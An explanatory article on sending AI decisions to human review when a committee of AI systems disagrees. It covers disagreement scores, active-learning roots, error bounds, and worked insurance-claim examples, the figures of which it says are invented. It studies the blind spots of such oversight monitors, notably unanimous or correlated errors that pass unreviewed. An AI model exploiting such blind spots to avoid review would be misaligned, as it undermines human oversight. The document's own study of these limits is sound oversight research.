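# Disagreement among AI systems as a signal for sending decisions to human review

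## What does it mean to escalate a decision when AI systems disagree?

Escalation on disagreement is a method of human oversight for AI systems that make more decisions than people can check. Several AI systems examine the same decision, software compares their outputs, and a person reviews the decision only if the outputs conflict. All other decisions take effect without human review. The method belongs to the field of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the field in use: the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, and the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. Escalation on disagreement most directly addresses the shortage of human time. It is less clear whether the method still works on a system more capable than anything that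 checks it.

### The arrangement

An insurer might let an AI system, the *delegate*, approve or refuse travel claims. For each claim, one or more other AI systems act as *critics*. A critic may judge whether the delegate's decision is sound, or it may decide the claim without seeing the delegate's answer, so that software can compare the two decisions. A critic can also be a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs. The delegate and its critics form the *committee*.

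The software compares the committee's outputs and computes a *disagreement score*, which is low when the outputs match and high when they conflict. The simplest score counts the critics whose answer differs from the delegate's. If a claim's score passes a threshold the insurer set in advance, the claim is *escalated*, meaning it goes to a human reviewer who can confirm or overturn the delegate's decision. Otherwise, the decision takes effect, and probably nobody looks at it again unless the customer complains.

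Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) built a version of this for driving in *Arguing Machines*. Their delegate was Tesla's Autopilot, a commercial product whose workings they could not inspect. Their critic was a neural network they had trained on video from 420 hours of driving to produce its own steering angle. Software in the car compared the two angles over a one-second window, and when the gap passed a constant threshold, a screen warned the driver, who could take the wheel. The comparison used only the systems' outputs, which is much of the method's appeal, since an organisation that buys its delegate from a supplier often cannot inspect it either.

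The parts can vary. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five AI agents moderate online comments. All five ran on the same language model but had different instructions: one put protection from harm first, another free expression, another the law. The committee counted as agreeing if at least four agents reached the same verdict. There was no separate delegate. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the agents shared whatever the underlying model had learned, including its blind spots. Disagreement can also be one trigger among several. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an AI judge scores the answers of a public assistant that works in three languages. Human reviewers receive the answers that look risky, score badly, are uncertain or differ clearly between languages.

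### Scarce reviewers and confident errors

The shortage of reviewers is easiest to see in software development, because companies keep records of who reviewed what. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI tools. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The rate of reverted changes did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect. They also consider the company an unusually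 favourable site for AI tools.

One company is weak evidence about others, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organisations and says it can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. AI developers face this pressure too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and Bodkin and colleagues quote its prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude generates it. People already leave some AI output unread. An organisation that cannot review everything needs a rule for choosing what to read, because choosing at random wastes most of the reading on decisions that were fine.

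A rule that needs less computation than running several systems would be to escalate whenever the delegate is unsure. This works when the delegate lacks an answer and spreads its probability over many options, but it fails when the delegate is confident and wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026) point out in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a confident model concentrates its probability on one answer whether or not that answer is right, so a measure of its own uncertainty cannot distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers. A second model with different training may give the wrong answer a low probability, and the disagreement then reveals an error that the delegate's own uncertainty did not show.

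### Four outcomes

When a decision is made, we can see whether the committee agrees but not whether the delegate is right.

If the committee agrees and the delegate is right, the decision takes effect without human review. If the committee disagrees and the delegate is wrong, the reviewer has a chance to correct the decision, which is the purpose of escalation. If the committee disagrees but the delegate is right, the escalation is a false alarm. It takes up the reviewer's time, but does harm only if the reviewer wrongly overturns the decision or has seen so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully.

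The dangerous combination is a *unanimous error*, in which all the systems agree on a wrong answer. Nobody reviews the decision, and the record shows that every system supported it. Lowering the escalation threshold does not help, because the disagreement score is already at its minimum. The insurer would have to escalate every claim to be sure of catching the error.

AI systems sometimes agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared one OpenAI model and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and on at least one of these they all chose the same wrong option. Ding treats this comparison as exploratory and notes that a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Two mistaken systems always match on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a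 claim, but on a multiple-choice question they may choose different wrong options and so trigger escalation.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which runs many models on the same application, treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults, but treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. In one of its migration tasks, the developers tried a second model only to save money. It disagreed with the first on a single unit, which revealed a wrong translation that had passed as correct.

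### A worked example: 1,000 claims

The following figures are invented. The insurer's delegate decides 1,000 claims, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. Two critics decide the same claims independently, each with about the same accuracy as the delegate. The disagreement score is the number of critics whose decisions differ from the delegate's.

| Disagreement score | Delegate right | Delegate wrong | All claims |
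|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both critics agree with the delegate) | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| 1 (one critic differs) | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| 2 (both critics differ) | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the insurer escalates every claim with a score of 1 or more, reviewers receive 95 + 55 = 150 claims. The *escalation rate*, the share of all cases that go to humans, is 150 / 1,000 = 15%. At six minutes a claim, reviewing these takes 15 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000.

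Of the delegate's 100 wrong decisions, 20 + 40 = 60 reach a reviewer, so the rule's *recall*, the share of all wrong decisions that it escalates, is 60%. The rule escalates 150 claims in total, so its *precision*, the share of escalated claims that the delegate decided wrongly, is 60 / 150 = 40%.

The remaining 40 wrong decisions are unanimous errors, so they take effect unreviewed. If reviewers correct every error they receive and leave the right decisions unchanged, the *residual error*, the share of all decisions that are wrong after review, is 40 / 1,000 = 4%, down from 10% without review. Reviewing 150 claims at random would catch only 15 errors on average and leave a residual error of 8.5%. But assuming perfect reviewers is optimistic. If they spot 50 of the 60 errors and mistakenly overturn 5 of the 90 right decisions, 40 + 10 + 5 = 55 decisions are wrong, and the residual error is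 5.5%.

Raising the threshold so that only claims with a score of 2 go to a human lowers the escalation rate to 5.5% and raises precision to 40 / 55, or about 73%. But recall falls to 40%, so even if reviewers make no mistakes, 60 wrong decisions stand, a residual error of 6%.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score ranks the claims without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the wrong decision has the higher score in 57.3% of such pairs and ties in 38.3%, so the AUROC is 0.573 + 0.192 = 0.765. Ties are common because the 40 unanimous errors have the same score as 810 right decisions.

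If the three systems made their errors independently, the critics would both miss only about 1 of the delegate's 100 errors. The 40 in the table require *correlated errors*, meaning that different systems err on the same cases more often than expected by chance, given their accuracies.

### Voting and stated confidence

Majority voting, which people sometimes confuse with escalation, also starts with several outputs on one case, but it settles the case immediately. Applied to the 1,000 claims, a majority vote corrects the 40 wrong decisions that both critics oppose, leaves the 20 that only one critic opposes, and introduces 15 new errors where the delegate was right and both critics are wrong. Adding the 40 errors that all three systems agree on gives 75 wrong decisions. The insurer uses no reviewer time, but its error rate is 7.5%, compared with 4% to 5.5% with escalation.

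Fridman and colleagues measured a similar gap with two image-recognition models. The better model alone ranked the wrong label first on 25.2% of images. Combining the two models' predictions without a human reduced this to 24.4%, while sending a human the 23.3% of images on which the models disagreed reduced it to 10.7%. The 10.7% figure assumes that the human is always right, which accounts for much of the gain. Sending the same human an equal number of randomly chosen images would have left 19.3% wrong, so the further drop to 10.7% came from using disagreement to choose the images. Wawer and Chudziak also object that voting treats disagreement as a fault to remove, whereas in a matter such as hate speech it may be the committee's most useful output.

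The decision to escalate can also rest on one model's confidence, without any critics. In the experiments of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a language model makes a prediction and then, seeing that prediction, chooses whether to act on it or escalate. Another approach asks one model the same question many times and treats the share of matching answers as its confidence. Ding tested this with 50 samples per question on gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. At least four-fifths of the samples matched on 77% of the science-question entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Ding accepts that taking the majority answer is a proven way to raise accuracy, but in this test the size of the majority was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

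A second model detects wrong answers better than the answering model's own uncertainty in some tests, but not all. Gorbett and Jana scored each answer by how improbable another model found it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without supporting text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75. The models were all small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters. Still, the results are a reason to keep a delegate's own confidence as an additional trigger, since it takes almost no extra computation.

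### Why systems disagree

Disagreement alone does not show why the systems disagree. Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove, for example when the insurer has introduced a new policy and the models have seen few claims under it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* lies in the case itself and would remain even with more data, for example when two witnesses contradict each other and no other evidence exists. A typical source of epistemic uncertainty is an *out-of-distribution case*, which is a kind of case that the models' training data did not cover. A claim arising from a volcanic ash cloud would be one if no such event appeared in the training data.

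A standard calculation counts disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Wawer and Chudziak consider this too simple, because models may also disagree over which values should prevail, or because of missing context, the wording of their instructions or chance. People disagree for these reasons too, and a single model's confidence may not reflect that disagreement. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a content-moderation model's confidence was no better than chance at predicting which comments would divide human raters (AUROC 0.46), and the model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded remarks on which the raters split.

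Such comments also make the rates in the worked example harder to apply. Recall, precision and residual error all depend on each decision being either right or wrong. When competent people disagree about a comment for good reasons, the reviewer must choose which standard applies, because there is no error to correct.

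## How is disagreement among models turned into a number?

The insurer's software counted the critics that differed from the delegate. That count ignores how confident each system was and how far apart the answers were. Most scores that keep some of this information come from *active learning*, a branch of machine learning that studies which examples a person should label to train better models with fewer labels. A score that suits that aim can miss wrong decisions.

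### Query by committee

Suppose a travel policy pays for flight delays longer than some cutoff, and a model has to learn the cutoff from past claims. The insurer refused a claim for a 2-hour delay and paid one for a 10-hour delay, so any cutoff between 2 and 10 hours fits the record. A label for a 12-hour delay would add nothing, because the claim would be paid under every cutoff that still fits. The remaining cutoffs split evenly on a 6-hour delay, so either label would rule out half of them.

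Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky built a general method on this idea in *Query by Committee* (1992). Their committee is a random sample of the models that fit all the labels so far. The algorithm searches for an example that splits the committee evenly between two answers, requests the correct label, retrains the committee with it and repeats. Ideally, each label would eliminate exactly half of the models that still fit, but for most kinds of model nobody can measure that set directly. The algorithm instead uses the committee to estimate how the set would split, and the larger the committee, the closer an even split comes to exact halving.

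Halving the range of possible cutoffs with each label is much faster than learning from random examples. If delays and possible cutoffs are evenly spread, ten halvings shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width, while ten random claims leave about a sixth of it on average. Random claims become less useful as the range narrows, because fewer of them fall inside it. Seung and colleagues derived the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Its error rate eventually falls exponentially with the number of labels when a committee chooses the examples, but only in inverse proportion to that number when the examples are random. They left open whether other models behave this way.

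In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) proved the exponential improvement for a wider class of problems, using a committee of two models. Their algorithm takes unlabelled examples one at a time. For each, it randomly draws two models that fit the labels collected so far, and requests a label only if the two disagree. If a share F of the fitting models gives one answer, the two disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), which is 50% for an even split and about 2% when 99% of the models agree.

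They also showed that an informative label need not reduce errors. If a problem has two separate cutoffs, an algorithm that always picks the most informative label could keep halving the range for the first cutoff and never narrow the range for the second. Each label would be as informative as possible, yet the error rate would stay high. Drawing examples from the real stream of cases avoids this. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a similar objection to a more recent score, arguing that what is most informative about a model's parameters may matter little for the predictions people want from it.

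### Useful labels and wrong decisions

Escalation resembles query by committee, an active learning method, since both send a person the cases on which models disagree. But active learning collects labels to improve future predictions, whereas the insurer wants to know whether the current decision is wrong.

*Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) describes a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A model with enough data will always predict heads and be wrong on 45% of flips, and further training cannot improve on that. A committee of such models agrees on every flip, so no flip is selected for labeling. This is the right result for active learning, because another label would not improve the models. But if the same measure decides which predictions go to human review, 45% of the predictions are wrong and none are reviewed.

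A miss also does more harm in oversight, because a wrongly refused claim that nobody reviews stays refused, while an active learner that passes over a useful example will probably meet a similar one later. Query by committee also gradually removes the disagreement it finds. In *Query by committee*, a tutorial for the active-learning library modAL, two classifiers of iris flowers start with quite different predictions and reach consensus after a few queries. But an insurer's critics don't change unless somebody retrains them, so reviewers may receive the same kind of claim repeatedly.

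The proofs of Freund and colleagues assume that the labels contain no noise and that the correct rule and the committee members are all random draws from the set of models that fit the labels. Under these assumptions, two committee members disagree exactly as often as a single member errs. An insurer cannot make these assumptions. If the committee members learned from records with the same flaw, they could all make the same errors, and the disagreement rate would understate the error rate.

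### Five models and three answers

Suppose five models decide whether to pay a claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it, and each gives a probability for every answer. On claim A, all five give 56% to full payment and 22% to each of the other answers. On claim B, three models give 90% to full payment, one gives 90% to part payment and one gives 90% to refusal, and each gives 5% to each of its other two answers. The mean prediction is the same on both claims. For full payment on claim B, it is (3 × 90% + 2 × 5%) / 5 = 56%.

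| Score, in bits | Claim A: every model unsure | Claim B: confident models clash |
|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0 | 1.37 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.86 |
| Average divergence from the mean | 0 | 0.86 |

All five scores use *entropy*, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers, where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and with three answers it can reach log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

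*Vote entropy* applies this formula to the shares of votes, where each model votes for its most probable answer. On claim B the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, which gives 1.37 bits. On claim A every model votes for full payment, so the score is 0. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan divide the result by its maximum, so scores from committees of different sizes run from 0 to 1. Vote entropy needs only final answers, so it works with systems whose workings and probabilities are hidden. It remains a standard choice, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists it first among measures of committee disagreement.

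A drawback of vote entropy is that it ignores how confident each model is. In another example from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, four models estimate the chance of heads for coins of different colours. For the red coin the estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60, so all four models predict heads and the vote entropy is 0. For the blue coin they are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the vote splits evenly and the vote entropy is at its maximum. They count this in favour of vote entropy, because better estimates could change the prediction only for the blue coin. An insurer using vote entropy would send every case like the blue coin to human review and no case like the red one, although by the models' own estimates a prediction about either coin is wrong at least 40% of the time.

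The *mutual-information score* uses the full probabilities. It is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions, which is 1.43 − 0.57 = 0.86 bits on claim B and 1.43 − 1.43 = 0 on claim A. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* as a way to find the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Calculating that reduction directly would mean updating the model for every candidate example and every label it might receive. They instead calculated the same quantity as a difference between two entropies of the predictions, which is far easier to compute. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), and it is still in use. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses it to choose where in an image a person should give a segmentation model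 its next prompt.

On the blue coin the mutual-information score is below 0.01 bits, because estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 are almost the same prediction. Mutual information is high only when the models' probabilities are far apart, so it ranks cases differently from vote entropy, which is high whenever their top answers differ, even if the probabilities are close.

The *average divergence* measures how far the models' probabilities are, on average, from the committee's mean. Each model's distance is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mean, which is calculated by multiplying each of the model's probabilities by log₂ of its ratio to the mean probability and adding the results. On claim B this gives 0.40 bits for each of the three models that favour full payment and 1.55 bits for each of the other two, an average of 0.86. This matches the mutual-information score because the two formulas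 are algebraically the same when all members have equal weight.

The individual divergences are useful in oversight because the committee-wide scores treat all members alike. Vote entropy and mutual information have the same value whether the lone dissenter is the delegate or one of the four critics. The first case is usually more worrying. An insurer can tell the two apart by looking at the delegate's divergence or by counting the critics that differ from it.

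### Numerical answers

If the models instead estimate how much to pay, the usual score is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the committee's mean. Estimates of £460, £480, £500, £520 and £540 have a mean of £500 and a variance of 800, or a typical distance of about £28. Estimates of £200, £400, £500, £600 and £800 have the same mean but a variance of 40,000, or a typical distance of £200. Variance doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a common scale. A £100 gap matters more on a £300 claim than on a £30,000 one, so the insurer may want to divide by the size of the claim.

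Krogh and Vedelsby showed in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) that the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance. When the variance is large, some members must therefore be far from the right amount, although their mean may still be correct. When it is small, all the members may still be wrong. If the right payment in the first case was £700, every model is at least £160 too low even though the models nearly agree. When Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave, disagreement and error rose and fell together closely but not perfectly.

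### What the two parts of the entropy mean

Claims A and B have the same total uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the mean prediction, but that total divides differently for each claim. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) expresses total entropy as the sum of the members' mean entropy and the mutual information. Many researchers read the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits this approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains that fixing a single model removes any doubt about which model is right, so whatever uncertainty remains in its prediction must come from the case.

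On this reading, claim A is like the case with contradictory witnesses, and claim B is like the case under a new policy, which each model has interpreted differently. A person who knows the policy could probably decide claim B, but might do no better than the models on claim A.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), however, argues that mutual information measures divergence between models rather than ignorance. Suppose none of the five models has learned anything relevant to a claim, and each spreads its probability evenly over the three answers. The mutual-information score is 0, so the standard split counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, just as it would if the models knew that the outcome was a fair three-way draw.

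An insurer that escalated claims based on mutual information alone would let claim A through, even though full payment is the wrong decision on 44% of such claims if the models' probabilities are accurate. If the insurer used the entropy of the mean prediction instead, it would escalate both claims. It could then use mutual information to guess which of them a better-informed person could resolve.

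### Deep ensembles

The split also depends on where the committee's members come from. In the theory behind BALD, they are random draws from a probability distribution over all possible models, given the training data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large neural network, so Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed a practical substitute in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks of the same type, typically five, on the same data and averaged their predictions. Each network started from different random weights and saw the examples in a different random order. The trained networks therefore have different weights, and they tend to agree where the data determine the answer and are freer to differ elsewhere. For this reason, researchers also use such ensembles to look for unfamiliar inputs.

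For numerical outputs, each network in a deep ensemble predicts a value and a variance around it. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted values. This sum divides the uncertainty in the same way as the entropy formula.

According to Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, Matan had already formed committees in 1995 by training networks from different starting weights, and also by training them on different subsets of the data. Krogh and Vedelsby also used subsets, withholding a different 40 of their 200 examples from each of five networks. Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that takes less computation. It runs one trained network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats the different outputs as a committee.

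A deep ensemble of five models costs about five times as much to train and run as a single model. Organisations that buy access to language models usually cannot train them, so they cannot build such an ensemble. They can instead assemble a committee from different suppliers' models, or give one model several sets of instructions. The same formulas work on these committees, but the members are not random draws from the models that fit one body of data. A high mutual-information score is therefore weaker evidence that more data would settle the question, since the members may disagree only because they follow different instructions or have learned different conventions.

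### Free-text answers

The scores so far assume that each answer is a number or comes from a fixed list. But language models write text, and two texts can differ in every word while meaning the same thing. Comparing them character by character would count "Refuse: the claim arrived late" and "Refuse, as the deadline had passed" as a disagreement. The simplest remedy is to have each model put its decision in a separate field with a few permitted values, and to compare only that field. This needs no probabilities or repeated sampling, but it discards the reasons. If two models refuse a claim, one because it was late and the other because the policy excludes skiing, they would count as agreeing even though one or both reasons may be false.

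*Semantic entropy* compares the meanings of answers instead of their wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model the same question several times, used a language model to group answers that implied each other, and applied the entropy formula to the groups. If a delegate explains a refusal in ten different wordings, exact comparison gives the maximum entropy, 3.32 bits. But if six of them cite a missed deadline, three cite an exclusion and one cites a missing receipt, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits.

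The method works without access to probabilities, because the software can count the answers in each group. But every decision needs several samples and many comparisons, and the result depends on the model that does the grouping. If that model treats "pay £300" and "pay up to £300" as equivalent, the method misses a real disagreement. Long answers are harder to group, since two reports may agree on ten points and conflict on the one that matters. Farquhar and colleagues broke longer answers into separate factual claims and tested each one.

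Kossen and colleagues (2024) later trained simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, which avoids repeated sampling but requires access to those activations. Nikitin and colleagues (2024) replaced the strict division of answers into groups with degrees of similarity, so that two closely related answers count as less of a disagreement than two unrelated ones.

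Semantic entropy in this form measures how consistent one model is with itself. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only errors that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, because a model that repeats the same mistake every time has an entropy of 0. The formula can also compare different models. Suppose the delegate refuses a claim in all ten samples and a critic pays it in all ten. Each model's semantic entropy is 0, but the entropy of the pooled answers is 1 bit. Subtracting the models' average entropy from the pooled entropy gives the mutual-information score again, calculated over meanings.

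Gorbett and Jana's cross-model score requires a second model's probabilities for the words in the delegate's answer, but it needs only one answer and no comparison of texts.

### Verdicts and objections

A critic that judges the delegate's decision, instead of making its own, usually returns a verdict, a grade or a written objection. For verdicts, the natural score is the share of critics that object. Vote entropy and variance shouldn't be calculated from the critics alone, because both are 0 when every critic agrees that a decision is unsound, which is when review is most needed. The score has to measure how much the critics disagree with the delegate, in effect counting the delegate's decision as a vote in its own favour.

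Grades keep more information than verdicts but are harder to compare. One critic may give most decisions 8 out of 10 while another gives most of them 5, so a three-point gap may have nothing to do with the case. The software can correct for this by first subtracting each critic's average from its grades. Reward models raise the same problem, because their scores often have no fixed zero and are meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model.

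Written objections are the most useful output for a reviewer and the hardest to turn into a number. Counting them gives a misspelt name the same weight as a missed exclusion, so each objection has to be rated for seriousness. The score then depends on how harshly the critic rates its own objections or, if another model rates them, is also affected by that model's mistakes. But the score only has to determine whether the case goes to a person, and the software can pass the full objection on to the reviewer.

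## When does theory say that disagreement will reveal errors?

Disagreement can reveal an error only if at least one system does not make it. The share of errors that disagreement reveals therefore depends on how often the systems all make the same mistake, which cannot be calculated from their individual accuracies alone.

### Two systems

Suppose the insurer's delegate is wrong on a share *e* of claims, and one critic decides the same claims. The critic gives the same wrong answer on a share *q* of the delegate's errors. The insurer escalates every mismatch to a reviewer who is always right. The reviewer corrects every error that the critic does not repeat, so recall is 1 − *q*. The repeated errors go uncorrected, leaving a residual error rate of *e* × *q*.

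The table applies these formulas to yes-or-no decisions where the delegate and the critic are each wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, the critic is wrong on 10% of the claims the delegate gets wrong, the same rate as on other claims.

| | Independent errors | Strongly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the delegate's errors that the critic repeats (q) | 10% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
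| Residual error | 1% | 8% |
| Escalation rate | 18% | 4% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

The escalation rate includes both claims where only the delegate is wrong and claims where only the critic is wrong. Each kind makes up 9% of claims if the delegate's and critic's errors are independent, but only 2% if their errors are strongly shared.

An insurer could easily mistake the worse committee for the better one. In both columns, the delegate is wrong on half of the escalated claims, so reviewers would notice only that one queue was shorter. To estimate q, the insurer has to check some of the claims on which the systems agree.

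More possible answers can lower q. If a claim has three wrong answers and errors fall evenly among them, an independent critic repeats only about 3% of the delegate's errors. But if one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, both systems will tend to choose it.

With several critics, q is the share of the delegate's errors that all of them repeat. If the critics err independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, q is 10% with one critic, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. If instead half of the delegate's errors come from a clause that every system misreads, and the critics err independently on the rest, q is 55% with one critic, 50.5% with two and 50.05% with three. The residual error then stays above 5% however many critics the insurer adds. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, both critics repeated 40 of the delegate's 100 errors, so q was 40%. The value of q can't be derived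 from theory and has to be measured by testing real systems.

### What the disagreement rate proves

When two systems give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of cases, their error rates add up to at least *d*, so their average error rate is at least *d*/2. For example, if they disagree on 18% of cases, their average error rate is at least 9%. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) compared independently trained models on unlabelled data and also showed that disagreement gives a lower bound on error.

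The bound applies to the delegate and critic together, not to the delegate alone. If they disagree on 18% of claims, the delegate could be perfect and the critic wrong on 18% of claims, or the reverse.

Agreement puts no upper limit on error, because two systems that never disagree may both be wrong on every claim. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) states that, in general, two models that each err at rate e can disagree on any share of cases from 0 to 2e.

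Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build an alarm for AI judges that needs no answer key and no other AI system to check them. The alarm counts how often each judge gives each answer and calculates which accuracies those counts rule out. It goes off if at least one judge must be below the user's chosen minimum accuracy.

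In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, a human panel and OpenAI's GPT-4 each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, picking the better answer or declaring a tie. The panel chose the first chatbot 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. The two judges could have matched on at most 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 comparisons, so they differed on at least 8. If each comparison had one right answer, at least 8 of their 50 choices were wrong, an average error rate of at least 16%.

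*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) acknowledges that its alarm never goes off when the systems behave alike, whether they are right or wrong. It also states that exact error rates can be calculated without an answer key if the systems' errors are independent.

For yes-or-no decisions, a simple version of that calculation uses three systems. Two systems with independent errors disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

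d₁₂ = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁), which rearranges to 1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three systems give three such equations, one for each pair, and combining them gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

If every pair disagrees on 18% of claims, the right-hand side is 0.64. Then 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8, and the first system's error rate is 10%, assuming that each system is right more often than wrong. But if the errors are strongly shared, as in the right-hand column of the table, every pair disagrees on only 4% of claims. An insurer that wrongly assumed independence would then use the same formula and get an error rate of about 2%, although the true rate is still 10%.

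### Numerical answers and shared bias

For numerical answers, the relation between disagreement and error is exact. Suppose the right payment is *f*, the models' estimates are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and their mean is *V*. Each model's error has two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the right payment:

vᵢ − f = (vᵢ − V) + (V − f).

Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − f)² = (vᵢ − V)² + 2(vᵢ − V)(V − f) + (V − f)².

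The middle term disappears when we average over the models, because distances above and below the mean cancel. The remaining terms give Krogh and Vedelsby's result from the previous section, that the ensemble's error equals the average member's error minus the disagreement.

Since squared error is never negative, the disagreement cannot exceed the members' average squared error. But the disagreement puts no upper limit on that average, because the error of the mean can be any size.

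The five estimates in the previous section, which range from £460 to £540, have a variance of 800. Suppose the models were trained on records from before a new rule raised some payments, so that all five estimates are too low by the same extra amount on the affected claims.

| Shared bias | Disagreement | Average member error | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| £50 | 800 | 3,300 | 2,500 |
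| £100 | 800 | 10,800 | 10,000 |
| £200 | 800 | 40,800 | 40,000 |

Adding the same amount to every estimate does not change the distances between them, so the disagreement stays at 800. With a bias of £100, disagreement accounts for only 7% of the average member's squared error. If the rule affects only some claims, the disagreement score is the same for those claims as for the rest, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

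Krogh and Vedelsby expected the members of a strongly biased ensemble to compute very similar functions, and so to agree even on inputs unlike any in the training data. More unlabelled claims would let the insurer measure the disagreement more precisely, but to detect the bias it needs claims for which somebody has established the right payment.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved similar decompositions for several measures of error, including cross-entropy, which scores the probability a model gave to the right answer. They found that the decomposition does not carry over when each answer simply counts as right or wrong, because the effect of disagreement then depends on the right answers themselves.

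When a committee of five splits 3 to 2 on whether to pay a claim, the split does not show which side is right. If the majority is right, 40% of the members are wrong but the vote is right, so voting removes the error. If the majority is wrong, 60% of the members are wrong and so is the vote, so voting does worse than picking a member at random. The split is still a good reason to escalate, since at least two members must be wrong, but it does not show whether the delegate is one of them.

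### When one member is always right

The strongest guarantee requires no assumptions about probability. If at least one committee member is right in each case, then any answer they all agree on is right. The member who is right can differ from case to case, and nobody has to know which one it is. Under this condition, an insurer that sends every split decision to a perfect reviewer has a recall of 1 and a residual error of 0, even if most of its systems are poor.

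This premise is demanding, because for yes-or-no decisions it is the same as assuming that unanimous errors never happen. The guarantee then only restates the assumption, and it is useful only when there is a separate reason to believe that at least one member is correct. The premise failed in Ding's comparison of four models, described earlier, where all four were wrong on 6 of 46 questions.

In learning theory, one way to ensure that a committee has a correct member is to include every rule that could be correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) take this approach in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. In *selective classification*, a model may decline to answer. They assume that the correct rule is in a known set of candidates and that every training label is right. Their strategy discards each candidate that conflicts with a label, and answers a new case only if all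 the remaining candidates agree.

For the travel policy with an unknown cutoff, a refusal at 2 hours and a payment at 10 are consistent with any cutoff in between. The strategy refuses delays of 2 hours or less, pays for delays of 10 hours or more and escalates the rest. It makes no errors, because the correct cutoff is in that range.

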